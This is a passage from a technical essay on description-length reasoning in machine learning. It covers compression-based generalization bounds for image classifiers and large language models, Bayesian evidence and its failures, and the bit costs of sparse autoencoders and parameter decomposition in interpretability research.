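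Both averages are over networks drawn from Q. If Q contains a single network, the divergence is L ln 2 and the formula nearly reduces to the Occam bound. If many nearby networks work equally well, Q can be wide, which makes the divergence smaller for the same reason that the sender in the variational code gets bits back. However, the guarantee applies to a network drawn at random from Q, which is not quite the network that training produced.

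For a long time, such formulas gave error bounds above 100% for any network of useful size. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite, 2017) adjusted Q to minimise the bound itself, and obtained meaningful bounds for networks with millions of parameters trained on tens of thousands of examples, including 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST.

A year later, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied the idea to ordinary networks compressed by standard methods. It described its bounds as "far from tight", but estimated that an ImageNet classifier with 10% training error and 30% test error would get a sharp bound if it could be compressed to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size that compression then achieved. The Occam bound is consistent with this estimate, since for 30 kilobytes and about 1.3 million images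 it limits the classifier's test error to roughly 36%.

Lotfi and colleagues got tighter bounds by combining a random subspace with coarse weights. They tried various numbers of coordinates and of distinct weight values, kept whichever gave the best bound, and counted the bits needed to state those choices. The table gives the limits on test error, in per cent, that they list for the 2018 method and their own.

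| Data set | Guessing | 2018 method | Lotfi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 46 | 11.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 91.6 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 100 | 58.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 |

A limit of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 is still poor, given that ordinary networks are wrong on well under 10% of new images. But several changes move the limits in the same direction as real test error. Shuffling the pixels makes both worse, while training the network on other images first or giving it a structure that suits the data makes both better.

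### Language models

A document's words depend on one another, so the bound can't treat them as separate examples. It also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a loss with an upper limit, and a language model's loss has none. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) solves the first problem by counting each whole document as one example. It solves the second by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of V tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss on any token is then at most log₂(V/α) bits.

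"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" (Lotfi et al.) gives an upper bound on a model's expected loss on new text, based on the model's compressed size and the number of training documents. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the model had to compress to a very small size. Lotfi et al. therefore trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, in a random subspace of low-rank weight changes. The resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. It was the first bound for a large language model that was better than guessing, but the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

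*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead, so it can use ordinary models with weights rounded to a few bits. The guarantee is narrower, because it holds the contexts in the training text fixed and covers only new draws of the next token. Many continuations are plausible at the start of a sentence, so a good score still requires more than remembering the text.

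| Model | Limit, in bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 14.97 |

To check that 7.6 bits was a meaningful bound, they computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains on the text used for GPT-2. The best was 10.5 bits, for a chain that uses one preceding token. With four preceding tokens the bound was 22.4 bits, worse than random guessing, because the table of counts was so large.

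The Llama figures rise with size because the penalty grows with the square root of the number of bits, so ten times as many weights make it about 3.2 times as large. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, proved a tighter bound. Its main penalty is proportional to the number of bits per training token, which is much smaller than the square root of that number when there are far fewer bits than tokens. They applied the bound to Pythia checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. In their worked example, the limit is about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of 2, while guessing gives a loss of about 11. The limits improved as the models grew, though they left out the largest model because rounding its weights degraded it too much.

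The newest bounds come from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), which sends the model in a different way. The sender has a teacher model, and the goal is for the receiver to end up with a student model.

1. The sender and receiver start with identical students and the same random number generator.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate texts.
3. The sender picks one in such a way that the choice looks like a draw from the teacher, and transmits its number. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits.
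4. Both sides train the student on that text and repeat.

This applies the method from *Minimal Random Code Learning* to training data instead of weights. When the student already writes like the teacher, a step takes almost no bits, however unpredictable the text is, whereas a prequential code needs bits for every unpredictable word. For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the message came to about one bit per weight. Finzi and colleagues' formula then gives a limit roughly 0.7 nats above the training loss, compared with about 2.1 nats for 4-bit weights.

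Qiu and colleagues also found that, with the training data held at 2 billion tokens, larger models had better bounds as well as better test loss. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the best bound came after about one pass and further passes made it worse, which is consistent with gradual overfitting. The guarantee covers only the student model, not its teacher. Nobody has sent a large model this way at the full rate, because the time needed to find the right candidate grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the message without producing it, which is enough for a bound.

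### A lower ceiling is not a better model

In the 2023 experiments, the ordinary GPT-2 small had a loss of 4.35 bits per token on held-out text and a bound of 70.76, while the compressed version had a loss of 10.53 and a bound of 12.12. Choosing by the bound would therefore favour the compressed version, which writes ungrammatical text. The Llama table has the same problem, since the larger models generally fit the text better but the smallest has the best bound.

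The Occam bound and the description length can favour different models. Suppose two classifiers each train on 60,000 ten-way labels. One takes 1,000 bits to describe and gets 10% of the labels wrong. The other takes 20,000 bits and gets 1% wrong. With the corrections to the labels included, the total description is about 48,000 bits for the first and 27,000 for the second, so MDL selects the second. The Occam bound on test error is 18% for the first and 35% for the second, so it favours the first. MDL counts model bits and data bits equally, but the bound does not. Neither calculation measures test error, which might well be lower for the second classifier.

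Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, add that a bound can be reasonably tight without reflecting what makes a problem hard. They trained the same network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and calculated a widely used PAC-Bayes measure from the trained weights. At each sample size, the measure was nearly identical for the three data sets, though the network's actual error differed greatly between them. A second bound, based on the probability that randomly chosen weights fit the training labels, ranked the data sets correctly by error and tracked its fall as the training data grew. That probability is a form of Bayesian evidence, so the result gives some support to description length. However, the calculation approximates the network by a simpler statistical model and can't reflect anything that depends on how the network was trained.

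### The cost of learning and the quality of what was learned

The main evidence on the other side is the study of Bayesian evidence by Lotfi and colleagues. In their clearest example, they drew 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, whose coefficients shrink quickly as the frequency rises. They compared a model that used three frequencies with one that used all nine, each with a standard normal prior on every coefficient. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log evidence was 28.9 nats, against 53.8 for the three-frequency model, a difference of 36 bits in favour of the worse fit.

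The chain rule shows where those bits come from. The nine-frequency model predicts the first few points badly, because its prior gives high probability to large high-frequency waves that aren't in the data. From about 50 points on, it predicts better than the smaller model, but its evidence stays lower until there are 297 points. This is the catch-up phenomenon again. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model a prior that makes strong high frequencies improbable, its evidence was about the same as the smaller model's, and it predicted as well as before. A better code for the parameters therefore removed the conflict without reducing their number.

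They then ranked 25 image classifiers of varying depth and width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, once by test accuracy and once by the evidence, which they estimated with the Laplace approximation. With a narrow prior on the weights (precision 100, where precision is one divided by the variance), the rankings agreed to some extent. With wider priors (precisions of 0.1 and 0.001), the correlation turned negative, although test accuracy barely changed. Giving each layer its own prior width, tuned to maximise the evidence, made the correlation positive again. Tuning a single width for the whole network left it negative among the plain convolutional networks.

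Part of that negative correlation probably comes from the approximation. The Laplace formula adds a penalty for every weight, but in a singular model many weights add almost nothing to the description length. Approximation error can't explain the wave example, because its evidence is exact.

Their remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood. It is the same sum over predictions, without the first m − 1 terms:

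−log₂ p(xₘ, …, xₙ given x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

For the waves they set m to 85 and averaged over 200 random orders, and the nine-frequency model scored highest. Its printed score of 28.9 is probably a misprint, because it repeats the model's full evidence and is higher than so few points could produce at that noise level, but the ranking is consistent with the rest of the experiment. For the 25 image classifiers, the conditional score correlated positively with test accuracy at every prior width. The largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident, were exceptions to this trend.

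The full evidence counts every prediction from the first one on. That is right for comparing two theories of Mercury's orbit, or for a sender who has to transmit the first 50 points. Someone about to use a trained model already has those points and only wants to know how well it will predict the next one. In the earlier example of 1,000 measurements, the conditional score also removes the penalty for a wide prior, because that penalty fell on the first measurement.

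Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, connects a model's evidence with how quickly it learns and estimates the evidence from losses recorded during training. Lotfi and colleagues dispute the stronger claim that faster learners have higher evidence. In one of their examples, a model needs fewer data points than another to reach good predictions, but has lower evidence because its first prediction is so bad. Learning fast doesn't guarantee a good final model either. GoogLeNet was ahead of ResNet-18 on small subsets of CIFAR-10 but fell behind with more data.

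### When no model is true

In all these cases, enough data would have corrected the choice. In Grünwald and Langford's classification problems, the wrong choice persists even with unlimited data. The example below uses their construction with round numbers.

Suppose there is an infinite list of classifiers for examples with yes-or-no labels. The first is wrong on a random 10% of examples. The others are always right on the 60% of examples that are easy. On the 40% that are hard, each in effect guesses at random, independently of the others, so each is wrong on 20% of examples overall. The first classifier is clearly the best choice.

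With 10,000 examples, about 4,000 are hard. About one classifier in 2^4,000 gets all the hard examples right by luck, and the list is long enough to contain one. Naming it takes roughly 4,000 bits, and the labels then take almost none. The first classifier takes only a few bits to name, but correcting its mistakes takes 0.469 bits per label, or 4,690 in total. MDL therefore selects the lucky classifier, which will be wrong on 20% of new examples. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of examples, so more data never reverses the choice. Grünwald and Langford proved that Bayesian prediction can fail in the same way.

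The problem comes from the code for the labels, which assumes that a classifier is equally likely to make a mistake on every example. Here all the mistakes fall on the hard examples, and no model on the list can express that. The Occam bound requires no assumption about mistakes, and it ranks the two classifiers correctly, with an upper limit on error of about 11% for the first and 37% for the lucky one. With 100 examples, the same problem would arise with a finite list of about a trillion classifiers, and a neural network can represent far more functions than that.

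Grünwald's proposed repair is to give the data less weight:

L(model) + η × L(data given model), with η below 1

At η = 0.5, the first classifier's total falls to about 2,350 bits. The lucky classifier stays at 4,000, and the best compromise, a somewhat less lucky classifier, needs about 3,100. In this problem any η below about 0.85 works. Nobody knows the right value beforehand, so Grünwald suggests trying several and keeping the one that best predicts each example from the earlier ones. In 2017 he and Thijs van Ommen showed that this helps in a more ordinary setting, regression in which some points are noisier than the model assumes. The fix is sensible, but the score is no longer the length of a message, and η is chosen by predictive tests rather than by compression.

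### A short code proves nothing by itself

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that results like the Occam bound have little to do with simplicity. Anyone can give a short codeword to a very complicated model, and the guarantee then applies to that model. The guarantee depends on few models having short codewords, and on someone assigning the codewords before seeing the data.

He is right about the mathematics, and the derivation above doesn't rely on simplicity. But committing to a code in advance is already a strong requirement. Only about a thousand models can have 10-bit codewords, so if one of them fits 60,000 labels well, luck is a poor explanation. If the code suits the problem badly, no model with a short codeword will fit the labels, and the bound will still hold but guarantee nothing useful. The bound can't settle whether codes that favour short programs or round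 numbers suit real problems, which is an empirical question.

Researchers may not keep strictly to the condition. Lotfi and colleagues count the bits for the settings they tune but none for the network's architecture, although people have spent years adapting architectures to data sets such as CIFAR-10. Choosing the best of 1,000 architectures adds only about 10 bits, which hardly matters in a total of thousands of bits. Tuning a continuous prior on the data can matter much more. In the study of Bayesian evidence, Lotfi and colleagues let a small neural network set the average prediction of a statistical model and trained it to maximise the evidence on 50 points. Beyond those points, the model's predictions were wrong and very confident. The prior had been fitted to the data it was scored on, like the code that gives one particular string the codeword 1.

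### Testing on held-out data

Holding data back gives much tighter guarantees than counting bits. With 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, the Occam bound for a single finished model has L = 0 and limits the gap to 1.2 percentage points. Choosing the best of 1,000 models on the same examples adds about 10 bits to identify the chosen model, which raises the bound to 2.2 points. The bound for the compressed network from Li and colleagues was 23 points.

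The tightest compression bounds partly rely on the same thing. Lotfi and colleagues' bound on CIFAR-10 error drops from 58.2% to 16.6% when they use part of the training data to choose the prior. They point out that testing that prior on the remaining data, with no PAC-Bayes theory, gives bounds about as good. They therefore consider bounds with a prior fixed in advance more informative about why networks generalise.

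*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares validation bounds with PAC-Bayes guarantees for small add-on networks that adapt language models to grade text. The PAC-Bayes guarantees were tighter for the more compressed add-ons. Add-ons that performed similarly got similar validation bounds, even when their description lengths differed by a factor of a thousand, so someone who only wants to know how good a grader is can use the validation bound and ignore description length.

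Description length has the advantage over cross-validation when data are scarce or there is a lot to tune. In Cueva's lottery simulations, MDL picked the right theory more reliably than cross-validation did. Gradient descent on the evidence can tune thousands of quantities at once, which would take an impossible number of cross-validation runs. Lotfi and colleagues found that the conditional evidence worked better for this tuning than the full evidence on small data sets, and that the two converged as the data grew. For their image classifiers, they calculated the conditional evidence by training on 80% of the data, using 5% for an adjustment and scoring the remaining 15%, which is very close to ordinary validation.

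None of these methods covers data from a different source. Lyle gives the example of a model whose accuracy falls after a hospital replaces an imaging device. Cross-validation can't reveal this unless the developer thought to include images from the new device, and the Occam bound assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

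## What does a non-zero activation cost?

Neural networks also produce data of their own, long lists of numbers called activations that they compute between input and output. Researchers who want to know what a network represents try to rewrite each list as a few recognisable parts, and description length is one way to measure how short the result is.

*Developing Population Codes By Minimizing Description Length* (Zemel and Hinton, 1993) splits the cost of sending a set of vectors into three parts. The code cost covers the code that stands for each vector, the model cost covers the instructions for turning codes back into vectors, and the reconstruction error covers corrections to the reconstructed vectors. The code cost and reconstruction error together make up the data term of a two-part code.

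In a simple scheme of this kind, the sender replaces each vector with the number of the closest vector on an agreed list. If the list has 1,024 vectors, this takes at most 10 bits, which convey little about the original. A richer code needs several hidden units active at once, each with its own strength, and sending the strengths takes bits. Zemel and Hinton gave each hidden unit a position in an imaginary plane and trained the active units to form a bump of a standard shape. With 100 units and 7 bits per number, sending every strength would take 700 bits. Sending the centre of the bump takes 14 bits, plus some for departures from the standard shape. They did not count the cost of the model, which they remarked "is usually ignored".

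### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites another network's activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a vector of the same length. The encoder computes a strength for every entry and sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by its strength and adds up the results. L0 is the number of entries with a non-zero strength, averaged over inputs. Researchers hope each entry will stand for one concept that a person can name.

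L0 changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Many SAEs are trained to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the sum of the strengths, but the sum term also pulls every strength towards zero. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) kept the k largest strengths and zeroed the rest, which fixes L0 at k.

A wider dictionary can have both a lower L0 and a lower error, and so look better, without finding anything new. Suppose every activation is the sum of one of ten colour vectors and one of ten shape vectors. A dictionary with 20 entries, one for each vector, reconstructs each activation perfectly from two of them. A dictionary with 100 entries, one for each combination, needs only one, so it has a lower L0, but its entries don't show that a red square and a red circle have something in common.

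Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active entry reconstructs everything perfectly while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". They also consider it unfair to compare the errors of dictionaries of different widths, because choosing among more entries conveys more information.

### The price of one active entry

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed replacing L0 with a bit count. The receiver has the decoder. For each input, the sender names the active entries and states their strengths. With D entries in the dictionary and B bits per strength, this takes at most

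L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Their example is a public SAE for the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, with about 25,000 entries and an L0 of 65. They use 7 bits for each strength, dropping the sign bit from an 8-bit number because strengths are never negative. Identifying an entry takes another 14.6 bits, so each active entry takes 21.6 bits and all 65 take 1,405. The activation vector has 768 numbers, which take 5,376 bits at the same precision.

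The formula gives more bits than necessary because it encodes the order of the list. The decoder adds the entries up, so their order makes no difference. There are 65! ways to order 65 entries, so leaving the order out saves log₂ 65!, or 302 bits. Specifying which set of 65 entries is active then takes log₂ C(25000, 65), or 647 bits instead of 950, and the total falls to about 1,100. An active entry now takes 17 bits on average. A 66th would add 15.6 bits, 7 for its strength and 8.6 for its name. Codes that give frequent entries shorter names would reduce the number of bits further.

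The comparison with 5,376 bits favors the SAE. As Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the comparison treats the raw numbers as exact. If the raw numbers may also have an error of 7% of the variance, an ideal code needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits for each of them. It needs the full 1.92 bits when all 768 numbers vary independently, by the same amount, and follow a normal distribution, which is the hardest case to compress.

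| Description of one GPT-2 activation vector | Bits |
|---|---|
| 768 numbers at 7 bits each | 5,376 |
| 768 numbers with a 7% error | at most 1,473 |
| 65 entries, listed in order | 1,405 |
| 65 entries, in any order | 1,102 |

Rounding each of the 768 numbers separately would add at most about a quarter of a bit per number, bringing the total to about 1,670 bits. Real activations, however, are easier to compress because they vary much more in some directions than in others. The SAE may still give the shorter description, but by much less than a factor of four or five.

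### A dictionary that contains the data

Ayonrinde and colleagues also use the formula to rule out the other extreme, a dictionary with one entry for every possible input. L0 is then 1, and D is 50,257¹²⁸, because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE was trained on sequences of 128 tokens. They report 13,993 bits per token, but their formula gives 7 + 1,999, or about 2,006. The reported number is 7 × 1,999, so they seem to have multiplied the terms instead of adding them. Their conclusion still holds because 2,006 is more than 1,405, but the margin is much smaller.

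A bigger problem is that no data set contains every possible sequence. A billion tokens of text produce at most a billion activation vectors. A dictionary that stores each of them reconstructs them all exactly and needs 37 bits per token, with 30 to identify the right vector and 7 for its strength. If we count only the bits for active entries, this lookup table needs one-thirtieth as many as the real SAE.

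Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the dictionary's length because it doesn't grow with the data, which is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size. At 8 bits per number, a dictionary of 25,000 entries with 768 numbers each takes about 154 million bits. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw activations at 7 bits per number, so its savings match the dictionary's length after about 39,000 tokens. Compared with the 1,473-bit code, it saves only 68 bits per token, so this takes more than two million tokens. Spread over a billion tokens, the dictionary adds 0.15 bits to each.

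But the lookup table grows with the data. Each new token adds an entry of 768 numbers, or 6,144 bits, which brings the total to about 6,180 bits per token, more than the raw activations take. The dictionary's length is therefore negligible for ordinary SAEs, but the score must include it to reject the lookup table, which is the most important SAE to rule out.

Between these extremes, the bits for naming entries do little to limit the width. In the example with colours and shapes, the 20-entry dictionary takes 2 × (B + 4.3) bits and the 100-entry dictionary of combinations takes B + 6.6. The combinations therefore score better under the formula, as they do under L0, and only the 80 extra dictionary entries count against them.

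Something similar happens with real SAEs. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the error of SAEs trained on GPT-4's activations from the dictionary's width and L0. The table shows dictionaries for which the formula predicts the same error, 39% of the variance, with their bit counts at B = 7.

| L0 | Width needed | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 17,000 | 5,400 |
| 128 | 33,000 | 2,800 |
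| 64 | 81,000 | 1,500 |

Halving L0 requires a dictionary 2 to 2.5 times as wide, which adds only about one bit to the number needed to identify each active entry. The bits that describe the dictionary itself add little per token when there is a lot of data. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, which has 16 million entries, on 40 billion tokens. At 8 bits per number, its dictionary adds about 3 bits per token for every 1,000 numbers in an activation vector. Minimizing description length therefore rules out the lookup table, but it agrees with minimizing L0 over the range of widths tabulated.

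### Points, strokes and whole digits

Researchers can use synthetic data to check whether a measure of this kind identifies the right dictionary width. In May 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team described such a test on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They generated sparse vectors, randomly projected them into 32 dimensions and tried to recover the originals with dictionaries of many widths. When they plotted the error against a rough measure of total information, the curve "bounced" at the width that matched the true number of components.

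Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for a similar turning point in the MNIST digits. These SAEs compressed the images themselves, not a network's activations.

1. They fixed a tolerance, a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images.
2. They trained SAEs with different widths and values of L0 that met it, typically for more than 1,000 passes through the data.
3. They rounded the strengths more and more coarsely until the error rose too far. About 5 bits per non-zero strength were enough, and the rounding changed the error by about 0.0001.
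4. For each entry, they counted how often each rounded value occurred, zero included, and computed the average length of the ideal code for those values. Adding up the entries gave the description length.
5. They chose the SAE with the shortest description.

Narrow dictionaries needed many active entries, and most of the bits encoded the strengths of those entries. The entries looked like small fragments or points that could belong to many digits. Very wide dictionaries needed few active entries but many bits to identify them, and their entries resembled whole digits from the data set. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its entries looked like pen strokes.

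The result is encouraging, because strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting. But it comes from one small data set, and the evidence that strokes are the best parts is how a sample of the entries looked. The procedure also leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which is harder to justify with 60,000 images than with a billion tokens. Each entry has 784 pixel values, so at 8 bits per value, every thousand entries add 105 bits per image. For comparison, the formula gives about 300 bits for an image with 20 active entries out of 1,000. Counting the dictionary would probably shift the optimum towards narrower dictionaries, and the best entries might no longer be strokes.

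### How much error to allow

The tolerance in step 1 is a choice, and reasonable measures of error can give very different impressions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations in one layer with the output of their largest SAE, the model kept 98.2% of the performance that it would lose if those activations were all set to zero. However, its loss was the same as that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computation.

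In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) chose the tolerance based on what the activations are used for. They rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely and fed the result to simple prediction layers that they kept fixed. Accuracy at recognising and outlining objects hardly fell until the error reached about 20% of the variance, but depth estimation got worse at about 10%. How accurate an SAE needs to be therefore depends on the task.

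Zemel and Hinton's accounting can compare SAEs with different errors, because the sender also transmits corrections. For a vector of 768 numbers, halving the unexplained variance shortens the corrections by up to half a bit per number, or 384 bits in total. In the GPT-2 example, 384 bits would encode about 24 more active entries. This puts L0 and error in the same unit, which a plot of one against the other doesn't do. But the sender must still choose a precision for the corrections, and if it is finer than anything the network uses, some of the bits will encode noise.

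### When splitting a feature saves bits

Wider SAEs often replace one entry with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. One SAE had dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts. Some splits reveal a real distinction, while others only make the dictionary larger. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a toy example to show how counting bits can distinguish the two kinds.

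Suppose two features, A and B, are each either present or absent, and each occurs in 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one entry for each feature and use both when both are present, or it can have three entries, for A alone, B alone and the two together, and never need more than one. The description length is the sum of the ideal code lengths for the entries, each sent separately.

| How often A and B occur together | L0, two entries | L0, three entries | Bits, two entries | Bits, three entries |
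|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The split always lowers L0, but it lowers the bit count only when the two features occur together in more than about 2.5% of inputs, well above the 1% expected by chance. Giving a frequent combination its own entry seems right, much as languages have words for common combinations of ideas.

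However, the penalty for the bad split is only 0.016 bits per input, and it comes from sending the entries separately. The three entries are never active together, so a sender could instead transmit one of four outcomes, which would take 0.938 bits, exactly the same as with two entries. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate codes so that people can understand each entry without reference to the others, a condition they call independent additivity. The third entry also adds 768 numbers, or 6,144 bits, to the dictionary. Even when A and B occur together in 5% of inputs, the split needs about 78,000 inputs to save that many bits.

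They also suggest arranging entries in a tree. Suppose 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those animals are birds. An ordinary SAE might have one entry for birds and one for other animals, with an L0 of 0.10 and a description length of 0.573 bits. In a tree, the sender first states whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. L0 rises to 0.15 because a bird activates both entries, but the description length falls to 0.569 bits. The tree seems a more natural way to organise the concepts, though it shortens the description by less than 1%.

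### Two explanations with the same score

Even with a fixed dictionary, L0 and error may not determine which entries explain an activation. Suppose the dictionary contains the vectors f₁, f₂ and f₃, and f₃ happens to equal f₂ − 3f₁. Then

f₁ + f₂ = 4f₁ + f₃

Both sides describe the same activation with two active entries and no error. If the label on f₂ is about punctuation and the label on f₃ is about refusing a request, the two sides lead to different interpretations of what the network represents. Critics call this incoherence. In practice, researchers use whichever version the encoder produces, but a different encoder trained for the same dictionary might produce the other.

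Description length can break the tie. If f₁ has a strength near 1 in a quarter of the inputs where it is active and near 4 in one out of 64, the first strength takes 2 bits and the second takes 6, so f₁ + f₂ is 4 bits shorter if everything else takes the same number of bits. This is better than choosing arbitrarily, but a difference of 4 bits in a description of 1,100 bits is weak evidence about meaning, and two descriptions can still have the same length.

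The shortest description also isn't always an explanation. GPT-2's activations depend only on its weights and the text, so a receiver who has the weights can recompute them from the text. Sending the text takes at most 15.6 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE's 1,100. Sending the weights as well would add about 2 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens. But an instruction to run GPT-2 on the text explains nothing about its activations. The requirement of independent additivity excludes this description, which would be chosen on length alone.

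*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently. The first is the number of things an explanation mentions, which is what L0 counts. The second is the length of the description in bits, and the third is Kolmogorov complexity. Recomputing the activations from the text does very well on Kolmogorov complexity but does not explain their parts.

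An SAE that gives short descriptions may also mix concepts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) studies a model in which each activation is a sum of perpendicular concept vectors. It uses L0 as the length of the message and treats the dictionary as shared. If every dictionary entry matches exactly one concept, L0 plus the error equals the average number of concepts present, so reducing either one raises the other.

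Entries that mix concepts can score better than separate ones. Suppose two concepts always appear together, in 10% of inputs. Separate entries for them give an L0 of 0.2, while one entry for their sum gives 0.1, both with no error. The single entry also takes fewer bits, 0.469 instead of 0.938. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that mixed entries are an optimal response to concepts that often occur together, so better training alone won't remove them. They also derive conditions that a measure of mixing should meet, and test existing measures on SAEs for GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models. None of the widely used measures clearly meets the conditions, and scores based on explanations written by language models do worse than much simpler ones.

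### Charging for the dictionary

Fel and colleagues count all the parts that Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out. Their total for each activation vector includes the bits for naming the active entries, their strengths, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. They apply the half-logarithm rule to the dictionary, giving each free number ½ log₂ N bits, where N is the number of vectors it helps to describe.

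They used the count to ask whether a dictionary should consist of single directions or of groups of directions that switch on together. For example, an edge in an image can have any orientation, and an SAE needs many entries to cover the full range. One group can represent the whole range, with the strengths of its directions giving the orientation. Groups also take fewer bits to name. Choosing 16 of 8,192 groups of three directions takes 164 bits, while choosing 48 of the same 24,576 directions separately takes 497.

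For DINOv3, groups of two to four directions gave the shortest description when directions within a group had to be perpendicular. The comparison with ordinary SAEs holds the number of groups and the number of active groups fixed, so groups of three bring three times as many vectors and strengths. The total description length includes both, and it was still shorter with groups. Without the perpendicularity requirement, the best group size was one, two or three depending on the settings, so grouping didn't always help. Fel and colleagues say that the minima are shallow and that only the general direction of the result is reliable.

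Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, add a penalty for each dictionary entry to the usual training penalties on error and on the sum of the strengths. The added penalty equals the largest strength the entry reaches on any sample. An entry that reaches a strength of 0.8 once adds as much as one that reaches it constantly, so rarely used entries tend to disappear. Zhao and colleagues interpret the three terms as code lengths for the error, the strengths and the entries.

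On patches of 8 by 8 pixels, their method concentrated on fewer entries of a 128-entry dictionary than a penalty on strengths alone did. Their probability model predicts that the best weight for the penalty on strengths is 1.31, close to the 1.33 they found by trying many values. But the charge per entry is much smaller than the number of bits needed to store one. Strengths can't exceed 1 and the charge has a weight of 1, so an entry adds at most 1 to the objective, or about 1.4 bits. Storing its 64 pixel values at 8 bits each takes 512 bits. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, infers that the total description is shorter because fewer entries are in use.

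### What researchers use in practice

Bit counts remain uncommon in work with SAEs. The core metrics of *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests, are L0 and "loss recovered", which is how much of the language model's performance remains when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited SAEBench's quality measures, which include how well a classifier can identify a text's language or a person's profession from a few entries. Mencattini and colleagues say that SAEs are currently evaluated on sparsity and squared error.

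Recent applications set the width and L0 by rules of thumb. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a dictionary four times as wide as the activation vector and picks the sparsity penalty that leaves about 50 entries active. This rule failed for one physical robot, whose activation vectors all shared an offset that made up 88 to 95% of their norm. No penalty gave an L0 near 50 until the offset was removed. A shared offset adds little to a bit count because the sender transmits it only once.

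*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) compares dictionaries by variance explained, by how often the reconstructed model ranks the same token first as the original, and by the share of entries that are rarely or never active. The last criterion discourages some waste, but it does not assign a description length to each entry. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats the dictionary's width as a setting the researcher chooses, distinct from the unknown number of features in the network.

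The amount of training is a practical obstacle, because Ayonrinde and colleagues' method requires training many SAEs with about the same error and keeping only one. They suggested adding the description length to the training loss instead, so that a single run could minimise it, but left that to future work.

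## What does it cost to say which parameters a network uses on an input?

Parameter decomposition describes a network's weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes only the activations they produce. It writes all the weights of a trained network as a sum of components, with the aim that only a few components matter for any one input. For example, one component might store the fact that the sky is blue. Removing it should change the network's output only on text that relies on that fact.

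Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, derived a training objective for such decompositions from the MDL principle. Their message names the components that an already trained network needs to compute its output on one input, rather than encoding a data set as a two-part code does. The score is the average length of that message over the training inputs. It leaves out the bits needed to describe the components themselves, and it doesn't convert errors into bits. Instead, the training loss adds a penalty, with a weight the researcher sets, if the named components fail to reproduce the network's output.

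### The price of an active component

The simplest weight matrix has rank one, which means that it reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. If there are C components of this kind, naming an active one takes log₂ C bits, and Braun and colleagues add α bits to state how strongly it affects the output. A component of higher rank is a sum of rank-one matrices, possibly spread over several layers. It needs only one name, but it takes α bits for each unit of rank, so each active component takes

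log₂ C + α × rank

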